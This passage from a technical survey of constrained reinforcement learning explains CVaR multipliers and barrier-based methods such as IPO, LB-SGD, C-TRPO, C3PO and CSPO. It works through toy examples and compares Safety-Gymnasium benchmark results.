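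Suppose the cost limit is 25 and, of ten recent episodes, nine had a cost of 10 and one had a cost of 110. The average cost is 20, which is below the limit, so an ordinary multiplier on expected cost would fall. The worst five episodes average 30, which is above the limit, so a multiplier on the CVaR of that worst half would rise.

Keswani and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and five random seeds. In the velocity tasks a robot incurs costs for moving too fast, and in the others a car or a point has to avoid unsafe areas or obstacles. The comparison with soft actor-critic and an ordinary multiplier was:

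| Task | Return, ordinary | Cost, ordinary | Return, Safe Langevin | Cost, Safe Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant velocity | 1,707 | 13.7 | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,777 | 7.2 | 2,828 | 0.0 |
| Walker velocity | 2,582 | 28.2 | 3,004 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer velocity | 14.1 | 26.9 | 13.1 | 2.4 |
| Humanoid velocity | 5,142 | 0.3 | 5,184 | 0.0 |
| Hopper velocity | 935 | 18.6 | 1,293 | 12.5 |
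| Car circle | 19.6 | 29.3 | 17.7 | 8.9 |
| Car goal | 11.9 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 10.1 |
| Point circle | 71.6 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 19.2 |
| Point goal | 15.0 | 20.0 | 11.0 | 16.9 |

The new algorithm's average cost was below the limit of 25 in every task, while the ordinary version exceeded it in four. The new algorithm also had the lowest cost in seven tasks, including one tie, when compared with all five other algorithms. It sacrificed a good deal of return in some of the other tasks. In the point circle task, for example, another algorithm had a return of 69.6 at a cost of only 4.0.

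Some runs were unsafe, which the averages don't show. In the Hopper and point circle tasks, the reported spreads of 23.4 and 20.2 are too large for every run to have stayed between 0 and 25. Keswani and colleagues also made the policies deterministic before measuring cost, which can change whether a policy meets a limit. In the machine example, a policy with p = 0.4 would become "always slow", but under a limit of 0.6, a policy with p = 0.6 would become "always fast" and exceed the limit.

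The paper's theory covers the accuracy of the CVaR estimate and the strength of the multiplier's response, but not safety during training. The multiplier responds to past episodes, so the agent may have to exceed the limit before the multiplier rises enough. Even a policy that meets the CVaR limit can exceed a cost of 25 in some episodes. If costs above the median follow an exponential distribution, the paper's bound allows up to 18% of episodes to exceed 25.

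A driving simulator was a harder test. Each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.1 per episode. The new algorithm settled at a lower cost than the others, but none met the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

In a separate comparison of CVaR levels, the agent's cost stayed around or above the limit when training used the ordinary average cost, and fell when training concentrated on worse episodes. This supports the CVaR multiplier but does not show what entropy contributed.

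The comparison algorithms include versions of TD3, which is similar to soft actor-critic but has a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, so they allow a rough check on the effect of entropy. With an ordinary multiplier, TD3 exceeded the limit in two of the ten tasks and soft actor-critic in four. With a PID-controlled multiplier, TD3 exceeded it in five and soft actor-critic in three. The two methods differ in other ways too, but these results show no consistent safety benefit from the entropy bonus when a multiplier is already used.

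## Enforcing constraints with a barrier on cost

A Lagrange multiplier usually rises only after the cost has gone over the limit. A barrier on cost acts earlier, because its penalty grows as the expected cost approaches the limit. The standard version rewards the agent for the logarithm of the margin that remains. With limits d₁ to d_m on the expected costs C₁ to C_m, the agent maximises

R(π) + η Σᵢ log(dᵢ − Cᵢ(π))

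where η is now the weight on the barrier, not a step size.

### The return lost to a fixed barrier

For the machine, the objective is p + η log(0.4 − p). Its slope, 1 − η/(0.4 − p), is zero at

p = 0.4 − η

so the operator gives up exactly η in return. At η = 0.01 the operator runs the machine fast 39% of the time. If η is above 0.4, the best choice is always to run it slow. No positive value of η takes the operator over the limit. Adding an entropy bonus with τ = 0.5 to the barrier objective pushes p up slightly, from 0.39 to 0.392.

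With m limits, the loss in return is at most mη. To see why, let π_η be the best policy for the barrier objective, and give each cost the price

λᵢ = η/(dᵢ − Cᵢ(π_η))

At π_η, the barrier objective has the same slope as R(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ(π)). This expression is linear in the occupancy measure, so π_η maximises it over all policies. Its value at π_η is R(π_η) + mη, because each term in the sum equals η. Its value at the best permitted policy π\* is at least R(π\*), because no term is negative there. Therefore R(π\*) − R(π_η) ≤ mη.

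In the machine example, the barrier gives a multiplier of η/η = 1 without a separate update, which equals the correct Lagrange multiplier without entropy. If the designer includes the limit of 0.4 twice, the loss is 2η, which matches the bound. If the second limit is a looser 0.5, the loss at η = 0.01 is 0.011, so even a limit that does not bind slightly lowers the return.

A smaller η reduces the loss but makes the objective harder to maximise by gradient ascent. At the optimum, the machine's barrier has curvature 1/η, so a gradient step small enough for η = 0.1 can be ten times too large for η = 0.01. A log barrier, like a multiplier with an entropy term, cannot enforce a complete ban on running the machine fast, because no policy would have a positive margin.

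### Interior-point policy optimisation

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) adds the log barrier to the objective of PPO, which stops rewarding an update once it has changed an action's probability by more than a set proportion. The paper writes the barrier weight as 1/t and proves that the loss is at most m/t. The proof treats a point where the gradient is zero as an optimum. This holds in the linear programme, but a neural network can have a zero gradient at a poor policy.

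Each experiment tested interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) with ten random seeds. In one task, an agent collects two apples among eight bombs and may hit at most 0.1 bombs on average. IPO was compared with a Lagrange multiplier method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a version of TRPO in which each update must keep the estimated cost within the limit. In this task and two others, IPO earned more reward than CPO and had a lower cost. The multiplier method did as well as IPO in the apple task, but its performance varied more during training and depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate.

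When Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit to one bomb, CPO's cost rose to the limit, while IPO's was only about 0.25 bombs for almost the same reward. Hitting bombs brought no benefit in this task, so the margin the barrier kept below the limit was harmless.

IPO has one hyperparameter to tune, t. A larger t gives more reward and more cost but slows convergence, so a designer can use binary search to look for a suitable value.

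IPO's weakness is that its algorithm has no separate rule for policies outside the limit, where the margin is negative. An untrained agent can start there, as one did when it hit about 0.8 bombs, eight times the original limit. The logarithm is undefined for a negative margin, but the gradient formula still gives a number with the wrong sign. For the machine at p = 0.41 and η = 0.01, the slope is 1 + 1 = 2, which pushes p further over the limit.

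### Keeping every policy within the limit

Gradient ascent with a fixed step size can jump over the barrier. Suppose the operator adjusts p directly, starting from p = 0.2 with η = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1. The updates give 0.295, 0.385 and then 0.417, which is over the limit.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prevent this by shrinking the step near the limit. They apply an algorithm by Usmanova and colleagues called LB-SGD, which allows the parameters to move by at most

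a / (√(Ma) + 2b)

in one update. Here a is a cautious estimate of the remaining margin, b is a cautious estimate of how steeply the margin changes in the direction of the step, and M limits how fast that slope can itself change. For the machine, M is 0 and b is 1, so an update can use at most half the margin. A second cap keeps the step small enough for the barrier's curvature, which grows like 1/a². With exact estimates and the same start, p goes to 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and 0.380, and then moves slowly towards 0.39.

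The agent estimates the costs and gradients from complete runs, without a simulator that can start from any state, and the theorem accounts for the resulting errors. With a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, every policy from the first to the last meets the limits on expected cost. This is safe exploration, whereas most guarantees in the previous section concerned averages or the final policy.

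The agent must begin with a known policy that has some margin under every limit, because otherwise its first policy could break one. Ni and Kamgarpour also assume that, near a limit, some change in the parameters increases the margin at a minimum rate. Otherwise, the margin can shrink to the order of exp(−1/η), and the agent would need an enormous number of runs to measure it.

To come within ε of the best return, the method needs about 1/ε⁶ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It makes about 1/ε² updates, and each takes about 1/ε⁴ runs because the agent has to measure a margin of order ε precisely. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a multiplier method that needs about 1/ε⁴ samples but only keeps the average violation at zero. They attribute the extra factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration, but leave open whether a better method could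 avoid it.

Their comparison also includes the entropy-regularised multiplier method of Ding and colleagues. When this method has to estimate values from samples, it needs a simulator and on the order of 1/ε¹⁴ samples. On a grid world, LB-SGD found the best policy with fewer samples than Ding's method. All three methods stayed safe throughout, but the experimenters had to tune the step sizes of IPO and Ding's method by hand.

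The constants in the theory are too large to use in planning an experiment. With a single cost limit and γ = 0.9, the bound on the number of samples contains a factor of 10²².

The convergence proof also relies on the policy staying random. It requires every parameter change that affects the policy to have at least a minimum effect on the action probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies break this condition as they become deterministic, and suggest restricting the parameters to prevent this. An entropy bonus would also discourage near-deterministic policies, so it could support a barrier method, although the bonus does not itself enforce the cost limit.

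### C-TRPO and the receding barrier

A fixed barrier lowers the return because its penalty remains after learning has finished. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, avoid this by putting the barrier into the distance between successive policies. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, maximises the estimated gain in return subject to

KL divergence + β · barrier divergence ≤ δ

where both divergences compare the new policy with the current one, δ limits the size of the update and β sets the strength of the barrier. Let b be the current margin, d − C, and b′ the new one. For a convex function φ, the barrier divergence is

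φ(b′) − φ(b) − φ′(b)(b′ − b)

which is how far φ at the new margin lies above its tangent at the current one. With φ(x) = −log x, this becomes

b′/b − log(b′/b) − 1

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two margins. Using up 10% of the margin gives a divergence of 0.005, using half gives 0.193 and using 99% gives 3.6, whether the margin is 0.2 or 0.002. If each update allows a barrier term of up to 0.193 and the KL term is ignored, the machine's operator can move from p = 0.2 to 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The operator never crosses 0.4, but can get as close to it as desired because each update measures the new margin against the current one.

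Once the policy stops changing, the barrier divergence is zero, so no penalty remains to pull p below 0.4. Mirror descent likewise reaches the unpenalised optimum because its reference policy moves with the learner.

Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small steps, a learner that starts within the constraints never violates them, and its return converges to the best the constraints allow. If several permitted policies achieve this return, the learner ends at the one closest to its starting policy, as measured by the combined divergence.

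In their experiments they used φ(x) = x log x, which is the entropy function applied to the margin instead of to a probability. It performed better than the logarithm. In the continuous-time version for the machine, a small margin shrinks like β/t under the logarithm and like exp(−t/β) under x log x. This resembles the earlier contrast between the log barrier on action probabilities and entropy.

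But x log x is finite at zero, which weakens the practical algorithm. In the exact theory, the divergence is measured from the current policy to the new one and grows without limit as the new margin shrinks to zero. The practical version reverses the order, so with x log x the barrier divergence rises only to b, the current margin. Once b is smaller than δ/β, a single update can use up almost all of the margin, leaving almost no room for errors in the estimated cost.

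The practical algorithm has to estimate how an update will change the cost, so it can still break the limit. When it does, C-TRPO ignores the reward and only reduces cost. In the experiments it continued until the cost fell to 80% of the limit, then resumed normal updates. This recovery rule also lets it start from an unsafe policy.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four navigation and four locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, training each algorithm for 10 million steps with five seeds. They measured final return and cost, and also summed the excess cost over all of training, as strong regret does. C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best methods, and its total excess cost was notably lower than that of the other high-return methods. P3O, which penalises estimated cost above the limit, had an even lower total excess cost but also a lower return.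 TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe at the end but had broken the limit more during training.

The C-TRPO paper credits the improvement over CPO to fewer and slower oscillations around the limit. CPO is the limiting case of C-TRPO as β approaches zero, and CPO's constraint affects an update only when the policy is already close to the limit. In the paper's experiments, removing either the barrier divergence or the 80% rule increased violations, so the barrier is not solely responsible for the reduction.

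### C3PO and the clipped linear penalty

Each C-TRPO update requires a costly calculation, and the barrier divergence is undefined outside the limit. C3PO, the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper, replaces the barrier with a simpler penalty. Because the logarithmic barrier divergence depends only on the ratio of margins, capping it is the same as capping the fraction of the margin that an update can use. Let w be that fraction and ΔC the estimated increase in cost. While the margin b is positive, C3PO adds the penalty

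κ · max(0, ΔC − wb)

to PPO's objective. The penalty is zero until the update has used its share of the margin, and then rises in a straight line with slope κ. If κ is larger than the Lagrange multiplier for the capped problem, the best update for the penalised objective is exactly the best one under the cap. For the machine, each extra unit of p adds 1 to the reward and κ to the penalty, so any κ above 1 stops the update at ΔC = wb.

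In the experiments w was 0.05, so each update could use at most 5% of the margin. The machine's operator could then raise p from 0.2 to at most 0.328 after 20 updates and 0.391 after 60. The cap shrinks with the margin, so it leaves no permanent bias. Setting w = 1 gives P3O, which lets a single update use the whole margin.

If the policy is already over the limit, C3PO penalises any estimated cost above the limit, as P3O does. The policy can therefore exceed the limit during training. The result that a large enough κ enforces the limit exactly assumes that the problem is convex in the policy and that the estimates are correct. Neither assumption holds for a neural network learning from samples.

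### Benchmark results

The C3PO paper reports results on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, averaged over five seeds after 10 million steps. The table gives return, then cost, for five of the methods. PPO-Lag is PPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | P3O | PPO-Lag | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,019 / 13.2 | 3,122 / 21.2 | 3,210 / 28.9 | 3,106 / 25.1 |
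| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 2,841 / 12.1 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 3,033 / 23.2 | 2,824 / 23.1 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,746 / 12.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 | 5,814 / 12.7 | 5,569 / 16.2 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,621 / 17.7 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 240 / 38.8 | 1,696 / 25.7 |
| Car button | 2.3 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.0 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 1.1 / 33.5 |
| Point goal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 19.3 / 23.3 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 20.4 / 28.2 |
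| Racecar circle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 29.5 / 20.2 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 29.8 / 23.1 |
| Point push | 4.5 / 20.2 | 1.0 / 25.3 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 0.7 / 28.9 |

C3PO, C-TRPO and P3O each finished over the cost limit in two tasks, PPO-Lag in four and CPO in five. Some overshoots were tiny, such as CPO's 25.1 in Ant, but C3PO's cost in the car button task was more than twice the limit. Milosevic and colleagues write that C3PO consistently earned more reward than earlier penalty methods based on PPO. That holds for the combined score, but P3O earned more than C3PO in Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

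PPO with no constraint had a cost of 887 in Ant and 976 in HalfCheetah, even though it limits how far each update can move the policy. Small, smooth updates therefore do not keep costs down by themselves.

The second benchmark comes from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, whose method improves the Lagrange multiplier. When the cost is over the limit, CSPO adds a correction to the multiplier:

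α · excess cost / (slope of the cost)²

To a first approximation, a correction step then removes a fraction α of the excess, however steeply the cost changes with the parameters. If the machine is at p = 0.5, its excess is 0.1, and a correction with α = 0.3 removes about 0.03. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it does not change which policies are optimal, but it also cannot prevent the first violation.

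Belouadah and colleagues tested 12 methods on nine tasks with five seeds, again with a limit of 25. They averaged the results over the last 100 rounds of training, leaving out the extremes. EPO is a penalty method that uses a separate network to set the penalty's strength.

| Task | CSPO | C-TRPO | IPO | EPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,043 / 18.0 | 3,124 / 26.6 | 2,755 / 13.9 | 3,134 / 24.3 |
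| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 5,451 / 15.9 | 6,270 / 30.4 | 5,746 / 13.1 | 6,415 / 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 2,749 / 15.3 | 1,826 / 23.8 | 2,102 / 10.9 | 1,841 / 24.6 |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 | 1,340 / 12.1 | 607 / 22.6 |
| Swimmer | 91.4 / 4.8 | 68.2 / 16.5 | 45.3 / 25.6 | 41.9 / 19.2 | 64.3 / 30.5 |
| Car button | 0.70 / 23.4 | 0.65 / 34.8 | 1.13 / 34.7 | 0.14 / 24.2 | 0.52 / 25.8 |
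| Car goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 | 25.1 / 25.2 | 27.7 / 26.8 |
| Point button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 | 6.4 / 24.3 | 9.1 / 24.1 |
| Point goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 | 20.2 / 24.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 |

CSPO stayed within the limit in every task, and in every task but HalfCheetah it had the highest return of the methods in the table that did so. C-TRPO finished over the limit in three tasks, all in navigation, and IPO did so in eight. An exact log barrier would have kept IPO below the limit, so these results show how far a practical version can fall short of the theory. Belouadah and colleagues point out that IPO needs a safe starting policy.

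CSPO succeeded by the end of training but was not safe throughout. In the three tasks for which Belouadah and colleagues give details, it took an average of 2.3 to 7.5 rounds to recover from a violation, depending on the task and on how steeply the cost changed. Each round is 20,000 steps, so the policy stayed over the limit for roughly 50,000 to 150,000 steps at a time. Belouadah and colleagues also used different values of α for navigation and locomotion, so CSPO had some benefit from tuning.

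The two benchmarks give different results for some of the same methods. PPO-Lag's return in the point goal task is 9.4 in one and 21.8 in the other, and its return in HalfCheetah is 3,033 in one and 1,841 in the other. With five seeds and such large differences between implementations, a lead of a few per cent means little. Each benchmark also comes from researchers proposing one of the methods.

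### Whether safety during training lowers the final return

Milosevic and colleagues dispute the common view that enforcing limits during training lowers the final return. For a finite problem, the linear programme shows that a path of safe policies always leads from a safe starting policy to the best permitted one. The path mixes the occupancy measures of these two policies, gradually shifting the weight from the first to the second. Cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so every mixture meets the limits, and the return never falls as the weight shifts.

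With a restricted class of policies, there may be no route to the best policy that satisfies the constraint at every step. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left for a reward of 1 or on the right for a reward of 2, and hitting the pillar incurs a high cost. Its policy is a narrow Gaussian distribution over steering angles, initially centred on the left. To move to the right, the centre has to pass through angles that hit the pillar. A policy that chose randomly between left and right would avoid those angles, but a single narrow Gaussian cannot represent that choice. A learner that always obeys a strict limit on cost therefore stays on the left, while one that temporarily exceeds the limit can reach the right.

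Unlike PPO-Lag, C-TRPO was designed to stay within the cost limit during training. Both methods finished within the limit in three tasks of the first benchmark and four of the second. C-TRPO earned 1% to 11% less return than PPO-Lag in four of these seven tasks and at least 49% more in the other three. These results give some support to the claim that safer training need not lower the final return, although the methods also differ in other ways.

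There is less evidence for the stronger claim that staying safe from early on helps the learner reach a higher return. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early may get stuck at a poor local optimum. But they picked their illustrative examples by hand, and report that C3PO stayed within the limit for most, but not all, of training.

Safe training may need more data even when it leaves the final return unchanged. Under Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee, the learner can approach the best return without breaking the limits, but it must measure small margins very accurately on the way.

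### Noise, function approximation and rare disasters

Barrier methods need accurate cost estimates most when the margin is small. Suppose the machine's operator uses p = 0.39 and estimates the cost from 100 steps. The standard error is 0.049, about five times the true margin of 0.01, and the measured cost exceeds the limit in 38% of such batches. The operator needs about 60,000 steps to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the margin. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on the accuracy of these estimates. They also report that raising β above 1 begins to lower the return, partly because the barrier divergence is noisier than the KL divergence. CSPO has a similar weakness because noise in the estimated slope of the cost changes the size of its correction.

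The barrier theorems also make assumptions about how the policy is parameterised. The two C-TRPO results require a parameterisation that can represent every policy, such as a table of logits, and they describe continuous-time learning with exact gradients. Ni and Kamgarpour allow a less flexible class of policies, but their bound on the lost return includes a term proportional to the square root of the approximation error, which more data cannot remove. The networks in the CSPO benchmark had two hidden layers of 64 units, and nobody has shown that such networks satisfy either set of assumptions.

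Even with perfect estimates, a barrier on expected cost allows rare disasters. Under a limit of 25, for example, a policy can have a cost of 20,000 in one episode out of a thousand and no cost in the rest.

Estimating the cost from samples makes this worse. A learner that samples 20 episodes per update has a 98% chance of missing the disaster. If it does, it measures a cost of zero and a margin of 25, so the barrier hardly restrains the next update. A barrier on CVaR would give the worst episodes more weight, but only once they had appeared in the data.
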